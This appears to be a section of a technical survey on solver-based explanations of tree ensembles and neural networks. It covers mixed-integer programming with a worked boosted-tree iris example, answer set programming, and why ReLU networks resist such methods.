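### Integer programming and answer sets

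Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) suits boosted trees because it handles sums of decimals directly. The program has a variable for each threshold test and each leaf, all restricted to 0 or 1. The solver first allows fractions, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper bound on the rival's lead. If the bound is negative, the rival can't win. Otherwise the solver may have to split the problem by setting some variables to 0 or 1.

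The bound can be better than adding up each tree's worst leaf. In the boosted-tree iris model, fix only the petal length of a Versicolor flower at 4.0. Taking the trees separately gives Versicolor a minimum score of −0.21776, which no flower can reach. The linear problem uses one variable, *s*, in both Versicolor trees for "sepal width below 2.95". When *s* is allowed to be a fraction, the lowest total for a given *s* is

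$$0.09047\,s-0.06659\,(1-s)$$

The minimum is −0.06659, at *s* = 0, which matches the true minimum. Because the trees share the variable, they can't each use a different sepal width. In larger models, fractional values can still produce impossible combinations of leaves, and the solver then has to keep splitting the problem.

MILP did well in the sensitivity and glitch studies described earlier. But MILP solvers usually work with rounded numbers and allow tiny violations of the constraints, so a proof that relies on a very narrow lead needs a safety margin.

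*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, the 2026 paper with the tree-by-tree check for boosted trees, uses answer set programming (ASP), a language for stating search problems as logical rules. The user defines what counts as an explanation, and the solver searches for explanations that fit that definition. ASP makes it easy to add preferences, such as avoiding explanations that mention age, or to ask for several explanations. Proving sufficiency exactly is still hard, because the proof has to cover every input that matches the fixed features.

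### Why neural networks are harder

Solver-based explanations have made much less progress on neural networks than on tree ensembles because the two differ in the structure a solver can use. Worst-case complexity doesn't explain the gap, since finding a counterexample is NP-complete both for tree ensembles and for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a standard component that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero.

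Each split in a tree ensemble tests one feature, so the prediction is constant within each box of the feature space. In a neural network, a ReLU in the first layer usually combines all the features, so it switches from zero to positive along a slanted boundary. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, although many may be impossible. Even when the pattern is known, the output varies with the input, so the solver still has to do arithmetic.

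Fixing a feature gives the solver less information in a neural network than in a tree ensemble. In the boosted-tree iris model, fixing petal length at 1.4 determines the output of four of the six trees. In a typical neural network, fixing one input leaves every first-layer sum uncertain, and that uncertainty carries into later layers.

Binarized neural networks avoid much of the arithmetic, but most networks in use are not binarized. A user with tabular data may not need a neural network, since tree ensembles often outperform deep networks on such data, as Izza and colleagues point out.
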